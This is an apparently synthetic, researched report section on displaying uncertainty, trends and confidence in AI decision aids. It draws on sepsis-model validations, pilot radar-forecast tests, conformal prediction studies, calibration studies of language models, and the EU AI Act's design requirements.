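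The dashed border appears only when the uncertainty might affect the response, and staff don't have to judge the width of an interval by eye. However, they could mistake the border for a sign of poor data. If the categories change at 50% and 75%, a risk of 49% with an interval from 47% to 51% gets a dashed border, while a risk of 62% with an interval from 52% to 72% does not, although the second interval is five times as wide. A nurse who took the border as a reason to repeat a test would retest the first patient instead of the second.

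Nourani and colleagues evaluated the interface in a walkthrough with experts. Walkthroughs are good for finding confusing features, but they aren't designed to compare how many errors people make with different formats.

### Dots and animations

A dot plot replaces the interval with outcomes that people can count. For the invented patient, it could have 20 dots spread along the risk scale, each representing a 5% chance. About six would be above the alert level of 0.50, so the nurse could count a chance of roughly 30% without understanding standard deviations. The dots can't show rare outcomes, since a 2% chance is less than one dot. A nurse might also mistake each dot for a previous patient.

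*Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (Fernandes, Walls and colleagues, 2018) tested quantile dotplots on decisions about when to leave for a bus. Participants earned more for better choices. Those who saw possible arrival times as 50 dots achieved 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw no uncertainty. They also did better than people who saw written probabilities. This is stronger evidence than a rating, because the experiment measured the quality of the decisions. However, bus passengers have a simple question, and they can read the answer almost directly from a dot plot.

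An animation shows one possible outcome at a time. With the two patients above, each frame would show a possible risk for both, and the second patient's would be higher in about 98 of every 100 frames. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots for Inferences About Reliability of Variable Ordering* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) found that people judged such comparisons much more accurately with animations than with error bars. For most questions about a single quantity, the animations made little difference.

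Hospital monitors are a bad place for this kind of animation. Staff are used to reading movement on a screen as a change happening now, so a risk that jumps between 0.38 and 0.55 would make the patient seem unstable. Watching enough frames also takes time, and a nurse who glances at the screen sees only one or two.

### Sets of candidate answers

When the output is a diagnosis or another category, a model can give a short list of possible answers. Conformal prediction chooses the length of the list so that it contains the right answer at a stated rate. It works with almost any model, even one whose probabilities aren't calibrated. The following example assumes that each patient has exactly one of several diagnoses.

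1. The hospital sets aside 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whom the model didn't learn from.
2. For each one, it takes the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It chooses a target, such as including the true diagnosis for at least 90% of patients.
4. It sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose this score is 0.85.
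5. For a new patient, the list includes every diagnosis with a score of 0.85 or less, which means a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives a new patient 0.80 for pneumonia, 0.12 for heart failure and 0.08 for chronic lung disease, the list of diagnoses contains only pneumonia. If it gives 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the list contains all three. A longer list therefore means the model is more uncertain.

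The guarantee comes from ranking all 100 patients' scores. If the new patient is from the same population as the other 99, the new patient's score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is on the list.

This 90% is an average over patients, so it is easy to misread. Suppose 80% of patients are easy to diagnose and their lists are right 95% of the time, while the lists for the other 20% are right only 70% of the time. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90%, but a doctor who expects 90% for a difficult patient is far too optimistic. The guarantee also fails if the hospital starts treating a different kind of patient. A plain list also doesn't show that pneumonia is more likely than chronic lung disease.

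*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a large online experiment with these lists. Participants named what was in a photograph after seeing the model's top answer, a list of fixed length or a conformal list. For easy images, people with conformal lists were no more accurate than the others, and sometimes less accurate. Conformal lists, especially short ones, helped somewhat with images unlike those the model had learned from, even though the guarantee doesn't cover such images. People may have benefited simply from having a few alternatives to check against the photograph.

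*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) compared conformal lists with fixed-length lists that contained the right answer just as often. People were significantly more accurate with the conformal lists. Much of the gain probably comes from the lists being shorter when the model's confidence is high, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from. Neither experiment shows that people understood what the 90% meant.

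The same method can produce an interval for a number. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Smart Home System to Detect Urinary Tract Infection Flare-Ups* (2025) reports a survey of 42 nurses who judged graphs of a model's predictions. They gave mixed feedback on the predictions alone and negative feedback on simple, uncalibrated intervals, which they found unclear. One nurse who commented on the conformal version said it could help decide whether to order a urine test. The survey collected opinions and didn't test how well the nurses read the graphs.

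### Trend and uncertainty in one picture

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney specialists and obstetric clinicians rated four features of a decision aid. A plot of the patient's risk over time scored highest for usefulness, at 82.8 out of 100, and the list of risk factors scored 81.3. The same clinicians gave the whole system only 63.9 for usability, and many found it unnecessarily complex. These ratings don't measure whether the clinicians read the plot correctly.

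Designers usually add uncertainty to such a plot as a shaded band. Readers have to follow the line for the trend and the width of the band for the uncertainty. The ward managers in Rollwagen and colleagues' study read the trend well but the uncertainty badly. A band can also lead planners to expect the outcome to stay inside it every day, and so to think that a sound model has failed when the outcome falls outside. A 95% band contains the outcome on 95% of days, so over 30 days the outcome should fall outside it once or twice. If the days are independent, the chance that it stays inside for all 30 is only 0.95³⁰, or 21%.

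Ljungberg and Kjellberg used a blurred blue area around their brightness forecast instead of a band with sharp edges. One of the four operators correctly described it as the margin in which the outcome might fall. Another didn't understand what the colours around the curve meant, and found the percentage a useful addition. On a scale from −2 to +2, the operators gave the design 0.9 for usefulness and 1.0 for satisfaction, but 0.67 for being understandable and trustworthy. With four people, one of whom rated everything negatively, these averages mean little. The second operator's confusion is more informative, because it shows that at least one experienced user needs more than a blur to understand the forecast's uncertainty.

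Weather maps are a harder case because a storm moves and changes while the forecast becomes more certain. Pilots of small aircraft often have only a loop of past radar images and have to imagine where the storm will go. Knecht and Frazier (2015), in *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight*, warn that pilots may use these loops to navigate between storm cells, with fatal results.

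Knecht's test for the FAA compared three loops of weather images. The first showed only the past, in three images ten minutes apart. The second added a single forecast for now and for 10, 20 and 30 minutes ahead. The third replaced that single forecast with a probabilistic one, whose colours showed how likely heavy weather was at each place. To make a probabilistic forecast, meteorologists run many models, or one model many times, and count how many runs predict heavy weather at each place.

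The 18 pilots each worked through nine scenarios on a laptop, three with each loop. With each loop, the storm grew in one scenario, shrank in another and stayed the same size in the third. The pilots had to keep at least 20 nautical miles from heavy weather, and could change course three times, at ten-minute intervals.

| | Past only | Past and single forecast | Past and probabilistic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
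| How much pilots liked it (out of 7) | 3.50 | 5.38 | 6.31 |
| How safe they thought it would keep them (out of 7) | 2.82 | 4.82 | 5.71 |
| Average time per scenario | 60.5 seconds | 82.3 seconds | 82.1 seconds |

The pilots rated both forecasts significantly higher than the past-only loop, with no significant difference between the two forecasts. They took longer with the forecasts, partly because those loops had seven images instead of three.

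The test can't show which loop kept pilots furthest from the storm, because the sponsors told Knecht not to measure how close the pilots came. The ratings are therefore good evidence that pilots want a forecast, but they don't show whether the pilots used it well.

Some pilots seem to have misunderstood the forecasts. When Knecht asked them to describe the loops, only a handful explained how the two forecasts differed, although some may have left out points they had already made. One pilot got the two forecasts the wrong way round. Another said the probability colours were easy to confuse with a radar echo, and a third pointed out that pilots are used to darker colours meaning a stronger storm. The single forecast used the same colours as the past images, and two pilots worried that people would mistake its predictions for real radar returns.

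A probabilistic map can also mislead pilots who know what the colours mean. Suppose the heavy part of a storm is a circle with a radius of 5 miles, and the error in its forecast position has a standard deviation of 10 miles in each direction. The chance that it will cover the forecast position is 1 − exp(−5² ÷ (2 × 10²)) = 12%. Twenty minutes later, the forecast position is the same but the standard deviation has fallen to 5 miles, so the chance is 1 − exp(−5² ÷ (2 × 5²)) = 39%. The colour there gets stronger only because the forecast has become more precise, even though the storm has not grown or moved off its expected path.

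Knecht warns that distant storms will therefore tend to look safer than near ones. His pilots said they would accept a 22% risk of heavy weather on average, though their answers varied widely. A pilot with that limit would fly on at a 12% risk, then have to turn at 39%, with 20 minutes less to do so. One participant described something similar, saying that an area first showed a weak echo and then turned orange and red, "forcing me to redirect late". This pilot had also mistaken the colours, which showed probability, for the strength of the storm.

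The outer edge of the coloured area also causes problems, because the area covers every place where the storm appears in at least one model run and is usually larger than the storm in any single run. Pilots who steer around the whole area may go further than they need to, and those who think it shows the storm's actual size will misjudge how the storm is changing.

Knecht suggests letting pilots stop the loop at any image and draw a ring with a 20-nautical-mile radius around the aircraft. They could then check whether a given level of risk falls inside the ring at a particular time, without judging the distance by eye. The pilots rated the ring 6.47 out of 7 for helpfulness with the probabilistic loop. Knecht recommends that later studies measure how close pilots come to the actual storm, which would show whether the ring and the forecast help them stay clear of it.

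## When the displayed trend or confidence is wrong

An operator who reads a display correctly can still make a mistake if the figure on it is wrong. Trends are especially prone to this because a computed trend is an estimate but looks like a measurement. The invented patient's risk of 0.47 has an error of 0.06, about an eighth of its size, while the slope of 0.08 per hour has an error about half its size.

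Software usually calculates a slope by fitting the straight line that comes closest to the readings. If n readings are spaced d apart, and each has an independent error with standard deviation s, the standard error of the slope (the standard deviation of its own error) is:

s / (d × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

With three hourly readings, this gives a slope error of 0.06 ÷ √2 = 0.042 per hour. A direct calculation gives the same result. The middle reading cancels out, so the slope is the last reading minus the first, divided by two hours. The difference between two readings has an error of 0.06 × √2 = 0.085, and halving it gives 0.042.

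The 95% interval for the slope is 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.042, or about −0.003 to 0.163 per hour. The readings are therefore just compatible with no rise in risk, and also with a rise twice as fast as the one displayed. The patient's risk is still probably rising, but a plain "up" arrow would overstate how certain that is.

Projecting a trend forward magnifies its error. The estimate of 0.55 at 13:00 lies two hours from the middle reading, so it includes the error in the line's height (0.035) and twice the hourly error in its slope (0.085). The combined error is √(0.035² + 0.085²) = 0.092, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.73 for the risk at 13:00. The estimate that the patient will reach the alert level in 22 minutes is just as uncertain. The patient would reach it in 11 minutes if the slope were at the top of its interval, and would never reach it if the slope were at the bottom.

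### Noise against delay

More readings reduce the error quickly. With five hourly readings, the standard error of the slope falls to 0.06 ÷ √10 = 0.019. But a line fitted at noon to readings from 08:00 onwards describes the slope around 10:00, two hours earlier. The table shows what happens when a patient's flat risk starts to rise by 0.08 per hour.

| Hourly readings used | Standard error of slope | Delay | Average slope shown 2 hours after the rise starts | Average slope shown 4 hours after |
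|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.085 | 0.5 hours | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 1 hour | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 2 hours | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.008 | 4 hours | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Two hours into the rise, the slopes from three, five and nine readings are all about twice their standard error. The longer windows have less noise, but they dilute the rise with older, flat readings, so they don't detect it any sooner. But after four hours, the slope from five readings is more than four times its standard error, while the slope from three is still about twice.

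Taking readings more often may not make the trend more precise, because scores 15 minutes apart often share the same blood results, so their errors are not independent. Nine readings at 15-minute intervals cover the same two hours as three hourly ones, and the formula, which assumes independent errors, gives a standard error of 0.031. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 at one hour apart, which fades steadily as the gap grows, the true standard error is 0.039, compared with 0.037 for three hourly readings with the same kind of error. In that case the six extra readings add no precision, and a display that relied on the formula would show an interval about a fifth too narrow.

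Correlated errors can also be harmless to the trend. If a model rates a patient 0.10 too high all day, the error cancels out of the slope, so the trend can still be right.

An arrow adds another problem because it is either shown or hidden, while the slope is continuous. Suppose the display shows an arrow whenever the slope from three readings exceeds 0.05 per hour in either direction. The arrow disappears if the invented patient's next reading is 0.47, which gives a slope of 0.045, but stays if the reading is 0.49, which gives a slope of 0.055. Whether the nurse sees an arrow can therefore depend on a difference of 0.02, a third of the error in one reading.

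A patient whose risk isn't changing would get an arrow in about 24% of hours, and half of those arrows would point up. On a ward of 100 patients where ten have a risk rising by 0.08 per hour and the rest are stable, about eight of the ten and 11 of the 90 would have an "up" arrow, so more than half of the "up" arrows would be false alarms. The designer could let an arrow appear at 0.05 and disappear only below 0.02, which would reduce flickering but keep a wrong arrow on the screen longer.

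### When the score moves and the patient doesn't

The formula covers only random error, so a fault in the data can produce a trend that looks far more certain than it is. If the hospital's data feed fails at noon and the software repeats 0.47 at 13:00 and 14:00, the fitted slope is exactly zero. The patient appears to have stopped getting worse, although their condition since noon is unknown.

A missing input can also move a score. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic advised them to discard scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available, because such scores had varied too much in its own tests. This avoids a misleading early trend, but 9.8% to 30.1% of patients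 with sepsis, depending on the health system, met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. The model had no usable score for those patients before sepsis began.

Treatment can also change the score. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a doctor's decision to prescribe them could change the displayed risk. If the treatment works, a falling score is correct, but it doesn't mean the patient would stay well without treatment.

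A software update can make a trend misleading without any visible sign. Both versions of the Epic model give scores from 0 to 100, but they are different kinds of model. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones could show a jump on the day of the update even if the patient's condition was stable.

Even within one version of a model, the same score can mean different things at different health systems. Catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. A rise from 20 to 30 would be entirely above the threshold at Michigan and entirely below it at Emory.

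Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, note that the score isn't an absolute probability, so a score ten points higher doesn't mean that ten more patients in 100 have sepsis. They tested the second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they judged each stay by its highest score (for sepsis cases, the highest in the eight hours before onset), the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the scores hour by hour, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

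The hour-by-hour figure matters more for a trend display, because a nurse watching the line sees each score as it arrives and can't know which will be the highest. That figure may understate the model's performance at some hospitals. The Boston hospitals used the general version of the model, while Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour horizon with locally tuned versions.

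Projections can also take a model outside the range of its data. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) lists extrapolation beyond the training context as a source of uncertainty in AI. In a simple case, if the invented patient's line continues at 0.08 per hour, the projected risk reaches an impossible 1.03 at 19:00. A nurse would spot that, but the projection of 0.95 at 18:00 has no better basis. A band based only on measurement noise would also be no wider for a type of patient missing from the training data.

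### How well calibrated are current models?

Calibration can fail when a model is used on new patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies had tested their models on outside data. It warns that hospitals differ in how often they take measurements and which data are missing. In *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators* (2026), a model for sepsis in children was tested on an outside group. Its predictions matched the observed rates over part of the range but departed from them at high predicted risks, where a wrong figure is most likely to affect treatment.

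Designers often get a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, rather than how often they are right when they express it. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), for example, small models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A chart of their stated confidence over time would show a flat line near the top. Confidence measures based on a model's next-word probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better, but many commercial models don't give designers access to those probabilities.

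Larger models can do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and required a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's newest at the time.

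Five models had Brier scores worse (higher) than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. Some of them may still be well calibrated, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates easy questions from hard ones. A model that always states 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. But no perfectly calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 is clear evidence of poor calibration.

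Good calibration on short questions may not carry over to harder work. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open mathematics problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. The researchers removed unclear and already solved problems, leaving 87. The model's average stated chance of solving these was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

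| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model greatly overstated its chances of solving the problems, but its estimates still partly separated the ones it solved from the ones it didn't (AUROC 0.714). It solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could sensibly use the estimates to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

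The way the model chose the problems probably makes it look more overconfident than it is. Even a forecaster who is right on average overestimates the chances of success on some problems and underestimates them on others, so a list restricted to high estimates will contain more of the overestimates. This selection effect is unlikely to explain a gap of 51 percentage points. The model also had more opportunity than its forecasts assumed, since it estimated its chances for one or two focused sessions and the researchers then had it work on the list for almost three weeks.

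### What people do with miscalibrated confidence

People shown a wrong confidence figure rarely notice. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each person chose from three cities, saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

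| AI's average confidence | Rate of adopting its advice | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An average error of ten percentage points in the AI's confidence, whether too high or too low, removed about 40% of the benefit. Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought the confidence was about right.

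In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was over- or underconfident, gave them feedback after every practice task and showed them the AI's overall results. About three-quarters now recognised the miscalibration. Participants followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, but they also rejected more of its right advice, and overall results did not significantly improve. Their trust in the AI's answers fell along with their trust in its confidence, although only the confidence was wrong.

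Longer practice seems to work better. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 rounds of practice at judging whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence. Participants thought they were checking which colour of dot was more common in an animation, but it showed equal numbers of each colour, so it couldn't help them. After each round, they learned whether they had judged the AI correctly.

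| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Participants in the overconfident group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They learned, for example, that an answer with a stated confidence of 70% was probably wrong. When the researchers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

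These results don't show that a hospital can leave recalibration to its nurses. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with a calculated AUROC above 0.99, compared with 0.714 for the mathematical problems. The participants also got immediate feedback, while a nurse may wait hours to learn whether a patient deteriorates, and may never learn if the shift ends first.

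The error also has to stay the same for long enough that users can learn to correct for it. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a US Army Research Laboratory position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues, notes that people's trust can lag well behind changes in a system's reliability. A nurse who has learned to subtract 20 points from an overconfident model's scores will underrate its warnings after an update fixes the problem.

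### Derived displays when a sensor fails

A wrong reading can make several quantities derived from it wrong. Suppose that in Vicente's simulated water plant, 8 units flow into a reservoir and 7 flow out at each step, so the volume rises by 1 unit per step. If the inflow sensor wrongly reads 7, the line between inflow and outflow shows that they are balanced, while the volume gauge still shows the water rising. An operator can detect the fault from this contradiction only if both the line and the gauge are on the screen.

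Noise is a milder test than a faulty reading because its errors go in both directions. St-Cyr and colleagues gradually increased the noise in selected sensors. People using the ecological display, which showed derived relationships, were faster and had fewer and shorter swings around the target than people using the other display.

*Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display when the plant had a full set of sensors. With only a minimal set, the display lost that advantage. The paper also describes an experiment by Burns that compared displays with different degrees of integration. People detected faults fastest with little integration, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when related data appeared close together. A separate raw gauge may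 therefore help an operator notice a fault, while a combined display may help explain it.

Borst and colleagues tested a sensor fault in simulated air traffic control, where participants received automated advice. A diagram around each aircraft used triangles to mark the headings and speeds that would bring it too close to another. The software drew these triangles from positions that the aircraft broadcast, while the main screen showed positions from radar. In the faulty runs, one aircraft's broadcast position lagged 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position. The misplaced triangle could leave a gap that looked safe but led to a conflict. Three of the four pieces of advice in each faulty run were wrong.

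The 16 participants were students and staff at Delft University of Technology who knew the diagram well. Half could click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft it came from, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, participants with these links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the error. The links made no significant difference in simple traffic, where people could match triangles to aircraft by eye.

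Finding the fault did not reliably lead people to reject the advice. Both groups often accepted wrong advice, and only three participants rejected nearly all of it. One reason was that people could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice, so many pressed "accept" to take control quickly and then changed the course themselves. Acceptance was therefore a poor measure of whether they believed the advice. The researchers had told all participants that position errors might occur, so an operator with no reason to expect a fault could do worse.

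### Making errors easier to catch

The simplest remedy for a doubtful trend is to show the readings behind it. If the three readings are visible as dots, a nurse can see that the line is based on very little data, or that one odd value causes the whole rise. Links to the source data can do the same for derived quantities, as in the air traffic experiment. These links don't help if the operator is looking at the wrong object, and a reused track number could still attach a correct trend to the wrong aircraft.

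The display should mark old and missing data. If the feed fails at noon, the trend line should end at noon with the label "no new data since 12:00". The display could also leave a gap where an important input was missing, and draw a vertical line at a software update or the start of treatment. These marks require only a record of what the software received and when, not an estimate of uncertainty.

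Designers can also leave out the arrow when the slope's interval includes zero. With three readings, an arrow would then appear only at slopes above 0.083 per hour, so the invented patient would not get one at noon. A stable patient would still get about one false arrow a day, because 5% of 24 hourly slopes would pass the test by chance. The rule also hides real changes. A patient whose risk is rising by 0.08 per hour would get an arrow only 47% of the time. With five readings, that patient would get an arrow 99% of the time, but only once the rise has lasted four hours.

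A missing trend arrow must not look like good news. Some clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have read a withheld score as a "no", and a nurse could similarly read a missing arrow as "stable". The display could show "direction unclear" when the interval is wide, and "steady" only when the interval is narrow and close to zero.

Correcting a miscalibrated confidence figure seems better than warning people about it, since Li and colleagues' warnings also made people reject good advice. If the answers a model gives with higher confidence are still more often correct, software can replace each stated figure with the success rate observed at that level. For ChatGPT, a stated confidence of 80–89% would become 38%. But that rate is based on only eight problems, and its 95% interval runs from about 14% to 69%, so the correction needs many more cases.

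The correction also needs regular checks, because the right one changes with the patients and the software. Each check needs enough patients to distinguish miscalibration from chance. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 0.47, about 47 should deteriorate, with a standard deviation of 5, so a count of 30 would almost certainly mean that the model was miscalibrated. The same 30% rate among 20 patients could easily be chance.

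Successful treatment complicates the comparison. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated for patients who get no extra care, and nurses responding to its warnings prevent a third of the deteriorations. About 31 of the 100 patients will then deteriorate, and the model will look overconfident. If the hospital lowered the scores to match, it would weaken the warnings that were protecting patients. Tuttle and colleagues avoided this problem by using scores the model produced before staff could see them. Once a model is in use, the hospital needs to record how staff responded to each warning as well as what happened to the patient.

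## Design requirements for AI decision aids

Safeguards such as marking old data or hiding an uncertain trend arrow need little code, but designers may have no legal duty to add them. Newer AI rules mostly require that people can understand and override a system, and they let the designer decide what the screen shows. The clearest legal requirement to show trends is much older and applies to nuclear reactors.

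### Reactors and military equipment

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added display requirements to its regulations. Section 50.34(f), which dates from 1982, requires applicants for certain reactor licences to provide a console that shows operators the plant's safety status. The console must be able to show "data trends on demand" and indicate when the plant is approaching or exceeding its limits.

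Owen's lunar-lander experiment supports showing past values, and the extra false alarms are a reason to show them only on demand. But the USS Vincennes incident shows that operators may not look up what they need. The NRC rule partly addresses this by also requiring the console to draw attention to a limit before the operator asks.

Two US guidelines call for information in a form that people can use directly, without converting or calculating. NUREG-0700 (Revision 3, 2020) is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for reviewing control-room interfaces, and it also has guidance on trend displays. MIL-STD-1472 (Revision H, 2020) is the military's design standard for equipment that people operate. Neither document is law, but NRC staff use NUREG-0700 to judge designs, and MIL-STD-1472 binds a supplier when a contract includes it.

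A decision aid should show the value the user needs rather than the data needed to calculate it. A plant controller who needs to know how long a tank will take to reach 80°C should see "23 minutes", not two temperatures and two times. A pilot should see that a radar picture is 14 minutes old, not when the weather service created it. The evidence for this principle is fairly good, and comes from Vicente's simulated water plant and from hospital charts that include early-warning scores.

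The general principle of showing operators what they need depends on someone first deciding what that is, which is its weakness. MIL-STD-1472 first appeared in 1968, two decades before the Vincennes incident, yet the ship's large screens couldn't show altitude. Crowe's proposal to display "ascending" or "descending" was far more specific than the general principle.

Revision F of the military standard, from 1999, also allowed displays where viewers had to judge how fast a value was changing from the digits alone. It required those digits to update two to five times a second. An aircraft climbing at 1,800 feet per minute gains 30 feet per second, so its displayed altitude would rise by 6 to 15 feet at each update. A viewer could see the climb while watching the digits, but after looking away would have to remember the earlier number to notice the change.

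Under MIL-STD-1472, designers should also limit information to what people need for an action or decision, and show it only as precisely as they need. The right precision can be hard to choose. Rounding the invented patient's risk of 0.47 to one decimal place would make the nurse think the patient had already reached the alert level of 0.5, even though one decimal place seems precise enough given the error of 0.06.

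Both documents grew out of work with instruments that measure physical quantities. A tank's rate of warming may be nearly as reliable as its temperature, but the error in the rise in the patient's risk was about half the size of the rise. If a designer applies the principle to a model's output and displays "rising 0.08 per hour", the nurse gets a figure that is easy to use but not very reliable.

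### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main design duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used to keep water and power supplies safe. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover a warship's decision aid.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as amended by 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems "with appropriate human-machine interface tools" so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to "correctly interpret" the output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and override the output or stop the system.

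The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, requires that deployers, the organisations that use a system, be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. *Article 15* also requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions. Neither article mentions trends, rates, projections, the age of data or the model's confidence in a particular output.

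A hospital screen that shows only "0.47" could therefore comply with Article 14. A provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the hospital to carry out, so a training session might replace a plot of earlier values. The wording also supports the opposing view, and a regulator could argue that a nurse can't "correctly interpret" 0.47 without knowing that it was 0.31 two hours earlier.

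The duty to make correct interpretation possible is the most useful of these for display design, because a provider can test it. Asking users a few questions with known answers would reveal a problem like the ward managers' misreading of uncertainty bands, but the three articles don't require this test.

The evidence for relying on awareness of automation bias is weaker. In Li and colleagues' study, people who were warned about an overconfident AI also rejected more of its good advice. People's ability to override an AI also depends on the details of the interface. In Borst and colleagues' air traffic experiment, people often accepted wrong advice because that was the quickest way to take control of an aircraft.

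Accuracy figures in a system's instructions may help a hospital decide whether to buy it, but a nurse caring for one patient needs something more like the record of the system's performance on similar cases that Gurney, Wang and colleagues tested. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires performance figures for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Those figures are closer to such a record, but the nurse would still have to remember them.

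An accuracy figure can also be true but unsuitable for the display. Tuttle and colleagues calculated an AUROC for the Epic sepsis score using the highest score from each hospital stay. A provider could declare that figure, but a nurse watching a trend line needs the hour-by-hour figure, which is much lower. Article 15 directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't specify which metric to use.

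The articles also don't mention calibration. A provider could correctly declare that a model is right 80% of the time and still display 95% confidence beside every answer. The general duty to make outputs interpretable might prohibit this, but a specific requirement to check displayed confidence against actual accuracy would be easier to enforce.

Article 15 has two other provisions that relate to misleading trends. Systems must be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies, which could cover a failed data feed, though the article doesn't require the screen to mark the last reading as old. Providers must also address feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, but only in systems that continue to learn after release. That requirement wouldn't cover a fixed sepsis model whose score rises because a worried doctor has ordered antibiotics.

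The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This suggests that lawmakers can prescribe how people check an AI's output when a particular use concerns them enough.

### When the EU rules apply

The EU AI Act's duties on transparency, oversight and accuracy for high-risk systems are law but, as of late 2026, don't yet apply. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as AI in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

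A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the deadline can also keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. This could discourage manufacturers from improving old displays, since adding a risk history or an uncertainty warning might bring the whole system under the new rules. It isn't obvious whether a new chart counts as a significant change.

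Machinery will get its own version of the requirements. Under the EUR-Lex text, the European Commission must write matching safety requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Medical technology got no such arrangement, which the industry regrets, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). A European Commission proposal from December 2025 could still change this by making the existing device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

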